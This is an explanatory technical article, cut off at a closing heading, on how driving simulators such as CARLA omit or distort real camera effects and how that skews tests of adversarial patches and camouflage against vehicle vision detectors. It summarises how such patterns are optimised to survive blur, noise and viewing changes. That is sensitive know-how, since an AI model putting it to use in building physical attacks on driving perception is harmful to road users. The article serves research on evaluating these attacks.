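# Camera effects missing from simulated tests of adversarial patches and camouflage

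## What does a real camera do to a scene that a game engine does not?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern placed in a scene to make a vision model err. Adversarial camouflage is a similar pattern that covers most of an object's surface, usually the bodywork of a vehicle. Both are a concern for automated driving, where neural networks find signs, pedestrians and other cars in camera images. Much of the testing happens in driving simulators, whose images come from a game engine. A real camera's lens, sensor and several rounds of processing each change the picture of a road sign before it reaches a detector, and a rendered image skips most of these steps. When an attack performs differently in the simulator and on the road, the missing camera effects are one possible cause, along with printing inks, lighting and the quality of the 3D models.

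### Patches, camouflage and the success rate

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) gave the patch its name and its best-known demonstration. An image classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed a printed sticker on the table and took the picture again, the same classifier labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the sticker did not cover the banana. The researchers had optimised the sticker's pattern by adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the classifier's score for "toaster", until the pattern affected the result more than everything else in view. Attacks on road signs usually aim instead to make a detector miss the sign or assign it the wrong class.

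A patch behaves like a flat overlay on one part of the image. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-PGA* that camouflage is harder to make because the attacker has to map a texture onto a curved, three-dimensional surface. But camouflage can work from many sides, whereas a patch on one door of a car is useless when the camera is on the other side.

Researchers test in simulation mainly to save time and money. *REAP*, a benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built on more than 14,000 photographed traffic signs, describes real-world trials as the most accurate method but also as slow, expensive and hard to compare, since each team uses its own angles, lighting and sometimes printers. In a simulator, the experimenter can put the camera anywhere. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) rendered a camouflaged car in CARLA, an open-source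 driving simulator, from eight elevations and at every two degrees around a full circle, for a total of 1,440 viewing directions. Its physical test used 1:24 scale models. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a full-size Audi but still relied more on simulation, with 2,500 CARLA samples to design the camouflage and 500 to test it, compared with 150 real samples for each paint finish.

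The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of frames or trials in which the pattern causes the intended error. For a sign that should vanish, Hingun and colleagues compute it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{signs detected without the patch but not with it}}{\text{signs detected without the patch}}$$

Suppose a detector finds 180 of 200 bare signs, then misses 90 of those 180 once the patch is on. The success rate is 50%, because the 20 signs it never found are not counted. Lyu and colleagues calculate it the same way for vehicles, using the car in normal paint as the reference. Other papers define it differently. Brown and colleagues counted how often a randomly chosen image was classified as the attacker's target class, and *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) subtracts the failures that occur without a patch.

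Camera effects can change this measure in two ways. A detection counts only if the detector's confidence is high enough and its box overlaps the true one enough, so a small shift in confidence can turn a failed attack into a successful one. The measure also excludes any sign the detector misses when there is no patch on it, so if blur makes the detector miss a bare sign, the rate changes even though the patch works just as well as before.

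### From the road sign to the detector

A camera produces an image in a series of separate steps, and a camera effect is any change that the lens, sensor, exposure control, processing or compression makes to the image. Security researchers often treat the camera as a single unit, according to *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks and defences along the image pipeline of autonomous vehicles.

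Light from the sign first passes through the lens. A wide-angle lens bends straight lines near the edge of the frame (lens distortion), and a lens focused at the wrong distance spreads each point of the sign over several pixels (focus error). Lenses also focus different colours at slightly different places, which leaves coloured fringes along sharp edges.

The sensor then collects light for a set exposure time. If the car moves during that time, the sign blurs in the direction of motion. A long exposure can turn the bright parts of the sign pure white, and a short one can turn its dark parts black. Most cameras set the exposure automatically from the preceding frames, so the same sign can come out lighter or darker depending on what surrounds it.

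A sensor's light-sensitive elements do not distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of filters. The most common is the Bayer pattern, in which each block of four pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters. Each pixel therefore records only one colour, plus random noise. CMOS sensors, which are widespread, usually read out their pixels line by line. The bottom of the frame is then captured later than the top, so a sign moving sideways looks slanted, an effect called rolling-shutter skew.

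The image signal processor (ISP) then turns raw sensor values into a viewable image. It estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels, which softens edges and makes colours bleed into one another. It may also remove noise, correct the colour balance and compress the range of brightness. The algorithms differ between manufacturers, and many are trade secrets.

Many systems then compress the image to save bandwidth, discarding fine detail that a human viewer would hardly miss. Last, software shrinks or crops the frame to the size the neural network accepts, which may leave a distant sign only a few pixels wide. D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, measured how an attack can weaken as the sign shrinks in the frame. They mounted printed patches on a stop sign in front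 of a small research vehicle and ran the detector on images from the vehicle's camera. At 0.30 metres, their largest optimised patches cut the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but at 0.90 metres they cut it by only about 0.01. Distance alone accounts for much of that loss, since fewer pixels fall on the patch.

The order of the steps matters. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, model the chain as lens, then sensor, then processing, and point out that information can be lost at each stage. A later stage may estimate the lost information but cannot recover it. Sensor noise also passes through every step of the ISP, so in the final image it no longer looks independent from pixel to pixel.

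### What a game engine computes instead

Game engines commonly start from a pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point. Nothing is out of focus and straight lines stay straight. Unless someone turns on extra effects, the whole frame shows a single instant and the pixels have no noise. Colours are already balanced because the engine has no colour filters with uneven sensitivities to correct for. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) notes that people who simulate robots with off-the-shelf engines often overlook all the processing a camera does after the sensor. The paper objects that engine makers have aimed for images that look realistic to people, whereas in these tests a perception algorithm views the images.

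A clean frame here is a rendered image with no model of a physical camera applied to it. Many papers instead use "clean" for an object without an adversarial pattern. Not every simulated image is clean in the sense used here. Unreal Engine, which CARLA is built on, has settings for exposure, motion blur and compression. It lacks a realistic noise model, so *TaCOS* (2024) added noise after rendering.

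The engine's last step is a tone curve, which converts computed light into pixel values that look right on a screen. This makes it harder to add camera effects afterward, because raw sensor readings are close to linear light, meaning they are proportional to the light received. Screens and image files use a curved scale because human vision separates dark shades more finely than bright ones. In the common sRGB encoding, a pixel value of 128 out of 255 stands for about 22% of the light of full white.

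A lens blurs a scene by averaging light, but a program that blurs a finished render averages stored sRGB values, which are not proportional to light. If a lens blurs a patch's thin black and white stripes into an even grey, that grey has half the light of white, which sRGB stores as roughly 188. Averaging the stored values gives 128, a much darker grey. Elmquist and colleagues had the same problem with noise. Their renders were in sRGB and they did not know the scene's actual light levels, which was part of the reason they used plain random noise instead of a physical noise model.

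### Why a pattern may suffer more than an ordinary object

A stop sign stays recognisable under moderate blur or noise because it is a large red octagon with four large white letters. Elmquist and colleagues found similar tolerance in two tasks, detecting traffic cones in a laboratory and labelling the parts of street scenes. Adding noise barely changed the networks' behaviour in either task. Imitating the ISP's colour interpolation, which they tried only in the cone task, also had little effect. Lens distortion and colour balance had larger effects.

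Camera effects may disrupt an adversarial pattern more than they disrupt ordinary object detection. The pattern is optimised against a particular model, and its effect can depend on fine edges and exact relations between colours, which lenses, noise reduction and colour processing alter. A camera effect that does not impair a cone detector might then disable a patch. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence on it is mixed.

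*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) starts from the finding that ordinary adversarial images often stop working after a minor change of angle, lighting or camera noise. Earlier physical attacks were designed on the assumption that the optics, sensor and image signal processor (ISP) would pass the pattern through intact. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) exploits slight differences between cameras' processing to build attacks on individual camera types. Whether a pattern works can therefore depend on the processing it goes through, at least when it is designed that way.

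Attackers have a standard answer to fragility. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, means optimising a pattern over many random changes of view, light and image quality instead of over a single image. For a patch, Brown and colleagues write the goal as

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here *A* pastes the patch *p* into a random image *x* at a random location *l* after a random transformation *t*, and *ŷ* is the class the attacker wants. The best patch is the one that does best on average over all these draws. Athalye and colleagues included camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors among their transformations when they 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and a turtle in only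 two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. The method's inventors acknowledge that nobody can sample the true range of physical conditions without modelling all of physics, so the attacker optimises over an approximation. The resulting pattern is prepared only for the camera effects included in that approximation.

Other results suggest that the camera may matter less than the hypothesis implies. Hingun and colleagues added random noise and colour shifts while optimising their patches, and the attacks grew no stronger. One detector's miss rate was 15.4% without these additions and between 15.4% and 16.1% with them. This evidence is limited because they inserted the patches digitally into finished photographs, so the test patches were never exposed to sensor noise and training against noise had little chance to help. Brightness and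 contrast, which automatic exposure also changes, had a clear effect. When the team stopped adjusting each patch to the light on the photographed sign, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for one detector and 14 for another.

Some patches may also work largely by covering part of the sign. D'Urso and colleagues tested plain black and white squares as well as their optimised patterns. With large patches at 0.60 metres, the black square lowered the detector's confidence by 0.146, more than any of the three optimised patterns did. A black square has no fine detail for a camera to destroy. With small patches at 0.30 metres, the plain squares had almost no effect, while the optimised ones lowered confidence by between 0.13 and 0.22, so the reduction there came from the pattern. Sensitivity to the camera could differ just as much between distances and patch sizes, and a fair test has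 to apply the same camera effect to the patterned object and the plain one.

### Errors in both directions

Leaving the camera out of a simulator can make an attack's measured success rate too high or too low. It may often be too high, because the clean frame preserves detail that the patch relies on and that a real lens and compression would wipe out. But a real camera also degrades the sign. A detector that is already unsure of a dim, blurred stop sign needs only a small perturbation to miss it, so the simulated rate may be too low if a patch that fails in a clean frame succeeds on the road.

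The detector can also introduce error. Lyu and colleagues found that models trained on real photographs did much worse on CARLA images, so they briefly retrained each one on 500 rendered samples before testing. Their simulated scores therefore come from detectors adapted to rendered images.

The most direct way to check what a real camera changes is to compare a photograph with a render of the same scene from the same camera position. Yuan and Zhang made such pairs for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, with about 305 images per scene. They attached a printed patch to each object, photographed it from many positions, estimated where the camera had been and rendered the same view. Their renders came from a 3D reconstruction of the photographed scene, not from a game engine. Over all pairs, the attack succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the renders,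 but these averages are close partly because larger errors cancel. For nearly head-on views closer than one metre, the attack succeeded in 62.57% of the photographs and 58.55% of the renders. Beyond three metres, it succeeded in 24.70% of the photographs and 42.17% of the renders. Yuan and Zhang think the excess at long range probably comes from the small number of pixels on the target and from errors in the reconstruction and the estimated camera position. They did not vary the camera itself.

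## Which camera effects do driving simulators render?

A simulator's camera has adjustable settings, and experimenters who don't change them get the developers' defaults. This section focuses mainly on CARLA because several of the camouflage studies described above used it and its developers publish its documentation and source code. CARLA's camera imitates some parts of a real one, often with effects borrowed from games, and omits others. Its defaults have changed between releases, so two experiments that used CARLA may have simulated quite different cameras.

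### The default frame

CARLA's *Sensors reference* for the versions built on Unreal Engine 4 lists a default frame of 800 by 600 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees for the RGB camera, the simulator's ordinary colour camera. That resolution is coarse for testing a printed pattern. A stop sign 75 cm wide and 10 metres ahead would be about 30 pixels wide in the image, and a 30 cm patch on it would be 12 pixels wide. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide with the same field of view, the patch would be about 29 pixels wide.

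One switch, `enable_postprocess_effects`, controls a group of six effects and is on by default:

- Vignette darkens the borders of the image.
- Grain jitter adds some noise.
- Bloom makes intense lights spill over their surroundings (default strength 0.675).
- Auto exposure adjusts the image to darker or brighter scenes.
- Lens flare imitates reflections of bright objects on the lens (default strength 0.1).
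- Depth of field blurs objects that are very near or very far. The camera focuses at 10 metres by default, with an aperture of f/1.4.

A default CARLA frame is therefore not strictly clean. But the developers say these effects are there "for the sake of realism", and they describe auto exposure as simulating the adaptation of the eye. Elmquist and colleagues object to game engines because their makers aim at human viewers, and that objection applies here too.

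CARLA adds grain to its camera images, but its documentation lists no setting for the grain's strength and nothing that links it to the number of photons a pixel collects. Much of the noise in a real image comes from light arriving in discrete photons. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100 (1%) from frame to frame, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10 (10%), so this photon noise is relatively stronger in dark parts of the scene. CARLA does have adjustable noise for its satellite-positioning and motion sensors. Its lidar, a laser scanner, has a setting for random distance error and by default drops 45% of its points at random to imitate losses.

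| Camera effect | Control in the Unreal Engine 4 documentation | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | strength, maximum length, minimum object size | 0.45; 0.35% of image width; 0.1% of image width |
| Focus error | focal distance, aperture | 10 m; f/1.4 |
| Lens distortion | six `lens_` attributes | see below |
| Coloured fringes | strength, offset from centre | 0 (off) |
| Automatic exposure | mode, brightness limits, adaptation speeds | on |
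| Colour balance | temperature, tint | 6,500; 0 |
| Tone curve | slope, toe, shoulder, two clipping points | 0.88; 0.55; 0.26; 0; 0.04 |
| Sensor noise | grain, through the general switch only | on, not tied to light |
| Rolling shutter | none | absent |
| Colour-filter mosaic | none | absent |
| Compression | none | absent |

CARLA's camera images have no rolling-shutter skew because every row of pixels shows the same instant. A comment in *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp*, the source file that controls the scene cameras, describes each capture as a snapshot of the scene. The user receives an uncompressed array of pixels, so any compression loss depends on the file format in which the experimenter saves it. The source file has an option with "compression" in its name, but it controls how the engine stores textures and is unrelated to the compression in a car's video link.

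### Lens distortion

The RGB camera has six distortion attributes. Two set the size of the effect in each direction (0.08 by default), two are coefficients (`lens_k` at -1.0 and `lens_kcube` at 0.0), and two control a circular darkening or cut-off (a falloff of 5.0 and a multiplier of 0.0). The documentation gives a permitted range for each but no formula, so a researcher who has measured a real lens's distortion has no obvious way to enter the result. The depth and segmentation cameras, which provide the ground truth for scoring a detector, have the same six attributes, so a user can distort the picture and its labels together.

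CARLA also has a separate wide-angle camera, with several standard projections. One of them is the Kannala–Brandt model, which describes how far from the image centre a ray lands as a function of its angle θ from the lens axis:

$$r = f\,\theta\,(1 + k_0\theta^2 + k_1\theta^4 + k_2\theta^6 + k_3\theta^8)$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels and the four *k* values describe the individual lens. CARLA's formula matches the one in OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, so a user can calibrate a real camera with OpenCV and copy the coefficients into CARLA. With CARLA's default values, a point 20 degrees off the axis lands about 3% closer to the centre than in a pinhole camera of the same focal length. At 45 degrees the difference is about 17%, and a patch there would be visibly squeezed.

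This camera reproduces the geometry of a real lens better than the RGB camera does, but its listed attributes do not include exposure, motion blur or depth of field. Neither camera has documented settings for both calibrated distortion and these other effects.

### Exposure, tone and eight bits

The exposure settings resemble those of a photographer's camera, with documented defaults of a 1/200-second shutter speed, ISO 100 and an f/1.4 aperture. On a real camera, a longer shutter time blurs moving objects and a higher ISO adds noise, but the documentation mentions neither link. It describes motion blur through separate attributes, with no reference to the shutter.

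According to its current documentation, CARLA sets exposure automatically by default from a histogram (a count of how many pixels fall at each brightness). Exposure can adapt only between a minimum brightness of 10 and a maximum of 12, and it adapts three times as fast to a brighter scene as to a darker one. In *release 0.9.7* (2019), exposure was manual by default, according to a comment in the sample code, so a patch study that kept that release's default settings would have had no automatic exposure.

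The documented default for exposure compensation also depends on the operating system. It is +0.75 on Linux and 0 on Windows. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.75 changes brightness by a factor of about 1.7. According to a comment in the source code, the correction was meant to bring the two systems into line because they seemed to produce different outputs from the same setting. The December 2026 copy of the source file still includes the Linux correction, but its value is zero. Hingun and colleagues found that attack success can depend on brightness, so a study that compares results from two machines should check the exposure compensation on each before attributing a difference to the pattern.

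The finished frame has 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels each for red, green and blue. The engine has already applied the tone curve, so the frame no longer contains the linear light values that a model of a real sensor would need. Source code from 2026 includes an option for 16 bits per colour, but this too captures the image after the tone curve. The code can also read out the engine's internal buffers, including those for scene colour and the motion of each pixel. These might be a better starting point for a camera model than the finished frame.

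Turning off post-processing in CARLA also changes the brightness scale, because the same source file then forces the output to be linear. In an 8-bit image, the darkest 1% of the brightness range gets about 3 of the 256 levels on a linear scale, compared with about 32 under the usual gamma of 2.2. A dark camouflage texture could lose most of its shading, and a detector trained on ordinary photographs would receive an unusually dark image. An experiment that compares images with effects on and off therefore also measures the change of scale, unless the researcher corrects for it.

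### Motion blur in the older versions

Unreal Engine approximates motion blur after rendering by smearing the image along the path each pixel has moved since the previous frame. CARLA's Unreal Engine 4 documentation describes the blur strength as a fixed number, 0.45 by default on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a motion blur strength of 0.45 means that the shutter stays open for 45% of the interval between frames, the exposure at 20 frames per second is 22.5 milliseconds. CARLA's developers put the daytime exposure of a machine-vision camera on an automated vehicle at about 0.1 milliseconds, more than two hundred times shorter. The implied exposure would also be the same at noon and at midnight, and it would double if the experimenter halved the frame rate.

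A second setting caps the blur at 0.35% of the image width, which is 2.8 pixels in the default 800-pixel-wide frame. Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign at 54 km/h, with the sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. The sign moves sideways in the image at about 180 pixels per second. The default strength would smear it by 4 pixels, and the cap reduces this to 2.8, still almost a quarter of the width of the 30 cm patch. A real camera with a daytime exposure of 0.1 milliseconds would smear it by about a fiftieth of a pixel. The older settings can therefore make simulated daylight images blurrier than real ones, whereas people usually worry that simulated images are too sharp.

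The documentation also misleadingly describes `blur_amount` as the strength of motion blur. The sample code for release 0.9.7 places it under depth of field, next to the focal distance, and the source file has a separate function for an amount of depth blur. Setting `blur_amount` to zero to remove motion blur would probably have changed the focus instead.

### Blur that follows the exposure

As of December 2026, the source file uses a different rule by default. It calculates how long a real camera would have exposed the frame and derives the blur from that time, in four steps.

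First, the code reads the exposure factor *E*, the multiplier that automatic exposure last applied to the scene's light. It converts this into an exposure value, a logarithmic scale on which each step up stands for twice as much light:

$$EV_{100} = \log_2\frac{1}{1.2\,E}$$

The second step gives the exposure time for a lens with f-number *N* at the sensor's base sensitivity:

$$t = \frac{N^2}{2^{EV_{100}}} = 1.2\,N^2E$$

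The default aperture is f/2, so *N*² is 4. Photographers usually assign full sunlight an exposure value of 15, which gives an exposure time of 4/32,768 of a second, or 0.12 milliseconds.

Third, the code keeps the exposure time *t* between 0.05 and 20 milliseconds. In any scene with an exposure value below about 7.6, *t* stays at 20 milliseconds.

Last, it divides *t* by the time since the camera's previous capture and uses the result, capped at 1, as the blur strength. At 20 frames per second, the strength is about 0.002 in a sunny scene and 0.4 in a dark one.

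The division makes the blur independent of the frame rate. The engine multiplies the strength by the distance an object has moved between captures, so the interval cancels out and the blur is the object's speed times the exposure time. This holds as long as the exposure is shorter than the interval, which would not be true of a camera running at more than 50 frames per second in the dark. In the default frame, the stop sign in the example would smear by 0.02 pixels in full sun and 3.6 pixels at night. The new rule doesn't change the separate cap on blur length, so if the cap's default is still 0.35% of the frame width, the night smear would again be 2.8 pixels.

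The new code also turns off an Unreal Engine feature that scales blur to a target frame rate measured in real time. When a simulator advances in fixed steps, as CARLA does in its synchronous mode, a slower computer takes longer over each step, so this scaling would make the length of the blur depend on the computer's speed.

The rule uses its own f-number and ignores the camera's aperture and shutter attributes, so changing the documented `shutter_speed` does not lengthen the blur. The f-number and the two time limits are engine-wide console settings, not camera attributes, so a study could publish its complete camera script and still omit them.

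### Higher gain without noise

Once a real camera reaches its longest exposure, it raises its gain, amplifying the signal and making noise more visible. The comments in the CARLA file describe this behaviour. According to one, beyond 20 milliseconds "darker scenes raise the gain instead".

The code does not add noise when automatic exposure brightens the render. The function that calculates the exposure time changes only the motion-blur settings, although the same file has a setting for film grain. If the light in a scene falls to an eighth of its level after the exposure time reaches its limit, automatic exposure can brighten the render eightfold without making it noisier. On a real sensor, the photon noise would be almost three times as strong relative to the signal.

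Night tests in this version therefore combine fairly realistic blur with unrealistically little noise. This is a problem for testing patches, because blur alone may weaken a patch, while noise may affect both the patch and detection of the bare sign. Researchers who want noise still have to add it after rendering, as *TaCOS* did, or connect a different camera model.

### Which release does what

CARLA has two parallel lines of development, one on Unreal Engine 4.26 and one on Unreal Engine 5. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announces the first release of the newer line and presents the change of engine as a large improvement in the fidelity of the camera sensors. The improvements it describes are in the lighting, the reflections and the detail of the 3D models. Its list of differences includes only one change to the camera's optics, which is that the release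 turns off motion blur at resolutions below 1080p to avoid visible errors.

| CARLA version | Engine | Motion blur by default |
|---|---|---|
| Unreal Engine 4 documentation | Unreal Engine 4 | strength 0.45, no size condition listed |
| 0.10.0, December 2024 | Unreal Engine 5.5 | off below 1080p |
| source file, December 2026 | Unreal Engine 5 | follows exposure time, at any frame size |

The 2026 source keeps the older size condition as a fallback. If the user turns off either exposure-linked blur or post-processing, the code disables motion blur in any frame less than 1,920 pixels wide or 1,080 pixels high. A script that leaves the frame at 800 by 600 would get no blur in 0.10.0 but exposure-linked blur with the later code.

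The source file has no release number, so it is hard to tell which packaged version first included the rule. TIER IV (2026), which develops the open-source driving software Autoware, announced its contribution to CARLA 1.0 in November 2026, shortly before the date of the source copy, so version 1.0 is a plausible but not certain candidate. The Unreal Engine 4 line has also continued. Release 0.9.16, which CARLA (2025) announced in September 2025, added features such as left-hand traffic and the export of scenes to other simulators.

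Other limits of 0.10.0 affect attack studies more than its motion blur does. Its weather is fixed to daylight, so researchers cannot test a patch at dusk, in rain or against a low sun. It includes only 11 vehicles, and the function for replacing an object's texture, an obvious way to apply camouflage, works only on some objects. The developers expected both lines to coexist for the foreseeable future, partly because some users depend on functions that had not yet been moved to the new engine.

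### Capture scripts and maps

The way an experimenter takes pictures can change them as much as the settings do. A newly created camera has no record of the scene's brightness. According to comments in the source code, it would start from a default exposure and take seconds to adapt, which produced a flash of white sky every time a user created a camera. The 2026 code makes the exposure jump to its target, so it settles by the second image, though the first is still rough. In versions without this correction, a script that saves only one frame from each new camera may collect badly exposed images.

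Textures can cause a similar problem because game engines load a low-resolution copy first and replace it with the full one when a camera is close. The 2026 code prioritizes loading around a new camera, because the first few captures might otherwise have to wait for full detail. An adversarial texture that has not finished loading would look blurred for reasons unrelated to optics. Discarding the first frames after creating a camera guards against both errors.

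Attack studies often photograph a parked car from points around a circle, as the 2025 paper on gradient calibration did at every two degrees. If a script moves one camera from point to point, the engine may treat each jump as real motion and blur the image. The 2026 code marks a camera's first two captures as cuts, so the engine ignores what came before, but it does not mark later jumps this way. The resulting blur would be negligible with daytime exposure times, but it could reach the cap with the fixed strength of the older versions.

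The choice of map can change the camera's image. The 2026 source code copies the map's post-processing settings into each camera, then restores the camera's own values for settings such as exposure and focus, but not for vignette strength. A patch near the edge of the frame could therefore appear darker in one map than in another, even if the camera's attributes are identical.

### Cameras in other simulators

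Project AirSim, a simulator mainly for drones that also runs on Unreal Engine, has a similar camera. IAMAI's *Supported imaging/capture camera customizations* lists a motion-blur amount between 0 and 1, automatic exposure based on a histogram, and a target gamma. It advises against a blur amount of 1.0 and judges by eye that 0.25 to 0.5 "looks reasonable". If the amount works as it does in CARLA's newer code, then at 20 frames per second the recommended range corresponds to exposures of 12.5 to 25 milliseconds, far too long for a camera in daylight. The setting is easy to change, and a researcher who knows the target camera's exposure time can calculate a suitable value instead.

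The simulated camera in NVIDIA's Omniverse, a 3D simulation platform not specific to driving, is now structured more like a real one. According to its change log, NVIDIA added a way to configure the sensor and the ISP in July 2025, and settings for the format of the raw sensor data that November. CARLA users can use this camera by exporting their scenes, because release 0.9.16 can convert CARLA environments and objects, including their materials and textures, into a format that Omniverse can open. Before comparing results from CARLA's camera and Omniverse's, the experimenter would need to check that the conversion preserved the colours of the patch or camouflage.

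## How do motion blur, focus error, rolling shutter and lens distortion change an adversarial pattern?

These four effects depend on geometry and timing, so a researcher who knows the camera and the scene can estimate their size before an experiment. The estimates below assume that the camera is on a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a square patch 0.5 metres wide. The patch hangs at camera height, 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the camera's path. The camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so it sees about 51 degrees from left to right.

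With a focal length of *f* pixels, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* appears *fW/Z* pixels wide. The patch is therefore 50 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel covers one centimetre of it.

### The length of the smear

A pinhole camera places a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead at *x = fX/Z* pixels from the centre of the image. The middle of the patch therefore appears 300 pixels from the centre. As the car advances at speed *v*, *Z* shrinks and the point slides outward at

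$$u = \frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{fXv}{Z^2} = \frac{2{,}000 \times 3 \times 15}{20^2} = 225 \text{ pixels per second}$$

Over an exposure time *t*, the patch smears across *b = ut* pixels, where *u* is its speed across the image in pixels per second. The smear is about 0.02 pixels at 0.1 milliseconds, 2.3 pixels at 10 milliseconds and 4.5 pixels at 20 milliseconds. The 0.1 and 20 millisecond values are the daylight exposure and the upper limit that CARLA's developers assume. The scene expands outward from the centre of the image, so the outer edge of the patch moves a little faster (244 pixels per second) than the inner edge (206). This produces radial blur, which *TPatch* (2024) measured from a moving car in low light.

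A smear of 4.5 pixels is short compared with a 50-pixel patch, but the pattern may contain much finer detail. Suppose part of it consists of stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave, with *p* pixels from one bright stripe to the next. During the exposure each pixel averages a stretch of this wave *b* pixels long. The average is another sine wave with the same period, and its contrast is the original contrast multiplied by

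$$M = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi b/p)}{\pi b/p}\right|$$

| Exposure time | Smear | Contrast left, 5-pixel stripes | Contrast left, 10-pixel stripes | Contrast left, 20-pixel stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 0.02 pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 ms | 2.3 pixels | 70% | 92% | 98% |
| 20 ms | 4.5 pixels | 11% | 70% | 92% |

The 5-pixel stripes repeat every 5 centimetres on the real patch. Doubling the exposure from 10 to 20 milliseconds nearly erases them, while stripes four times as wide lose only 8% of their contrast. If the smear is between one and two periods long, the light and dark stripes swap places and keep at most 22% of their original contrast. At 20 milliseconds, this happens to stripes with periods between about 2.3 and 4.5 pixels.

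Motion blur also has a direction. The patch in the example moves sideways across the image, so horizontal stripes keep their full contrast however long the exposure lasts. A bump in the road that tilts the camera up and down would blur the horizontal stripes instead.

Some of the detail that blur removes would never have reached the detector. Shrinking a 1,920-pixel frame to 640 pixels divides every period by three, so the 5-pixel stripes would repeat every 1.7 pixels. A pixel grid cannot record stripes with a period under two pixels, so these are lost even from a sharp frame. For such a detector, blur matters only on the 10-pixel and wider stripes. Some systems avoid the shrinking. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) cut each image into tiles, which preserves fine detail, because its sign detectors would not train properly on 2,048-pixel images reduced to 640 pixels.

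### When motion blur matters

Dividing the smear by the width of the patch in the image gives the share of the patch that it covers:

$$\frac{b}{w} = \frac{Xvt}{ZW}$$

Focal length does not change the smear's length relative to the patch. A camera with more pixels records a longer smear, but also a larger patch. The relative length doubles each time the distance halves, so 5-centimetre stripes lose as much contrast at 10 metres with a 10-millisecond exposure as at 20 metres with a 20-millisecond one.

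Other kinds of motion smear the image much more. When the car turns, every object in the image moves at about *f* times the turning rate in radians per second. A car rounding a street corner might turn at 30 degrees per second, which shifts the image at about 1,050 pixels per second. A turn this sharp would be made at lower speeds than 54 km/h, where the sideways acceleration would be 0.8 g. In a side-facing camera, a patch at distance *D* moves across the image at *fv/D*, without the reduction that applies when the patch is far ahead.

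| Situation | Image speed (pixels per second) | Smear at 0.1 ms | Smear at 20 ms | Share of patch width at 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 20 m ahead | 225 | 0.02 pixels | 4.5 pixels | 9% |
| Patch 10 m ahead | 900 | 0.09 pixels | 18 pixels | 18% |
| Patch 20 m ahead, turn of 30 degrees per second (rotation only) | 1,050 | 0.1 pixels | 21 pixels | 42% |
| Side camera passing the patch at 3 m | 10,000 | 1 pixel | 200 pixels | 60% |

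With a daylight exposure of 0.1 milliseconds, the smear is at most one pixel, even for the side camera, where the patch is 333 pixels wide. Missing motion blur is therefore unlikely to explain why a daytime attack works in a simulator but fails on the road, unless the camera keeps a long exposure by day, for example to capture flickering LED traffic lights. At night, blur can remove much of a pattern, especially at close range, in turns and in side cameras.

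The same calculation applies to camouflage, using the car's speed relative to the camera. If a camouflaged car drives ahead in the same lane at the same speed as the camera, its texture has no motion blur from travel, even on a motorway at night. With a 20-millisecond exposure, a parked car 4.5 metres long, with its near end where the patch was, is smeared by 4.5 pixels at the near end and 3.0 at the far end. A car crossing 10 metres in front of a stationary camera at 15 metres per second moves at 3,000 pixels per second in the image, so the same exposure smears its texture over 60 pixels, or 30 centimetres of bodywork. Large blocks of colour would remain visible, but detail finer than about 30 centimetres along the length of the car would mostly disappear.

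### How much an attack depends on fine detail

Blur can weaken an attack only if it removes detail that contributes to the attack. Patch designers usually penalise total variation, meaning abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, and a stronger penalty gives a smoother pattern. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the strength of this penalty for patches laid around cars seen from above. They inserted the patches digitally and measured the drop in the detector's confidence that an object was present.

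With no penalty, the patch cut the score by 33%. The cut rose to 81% at a weight of 1.0 and was 79% at 2.5, then fell steadily to 47% at a weight of 40, where the pattern was almost a single colour. The noisiest patch was therefore the weakest, perhaps because shrinking the images to 256 by 256 pixels averaged away pixel-sized detail before it reached the detector. Patches with a moderate penalty probably rely on shapes coarse enough to survive a blur of a few pixels, but the experiment did not test this by blurring the images.

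Other researchers deliberately use coarse structure. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences for detectors that view cars from above, includes the same penalty in its attack so that low resolution does not blur away the attack's effect. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds patches from superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that the optimiser treats as one unit. Across different sizes, these patches stayed effective in more test cases than competing patches. Coarse structure protects against lost resolution, but a real test changes many other conditions too. Printed versions of the patches worn by people had only partial success and failed under most changes of position and rotation.

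### Tests with moving cars

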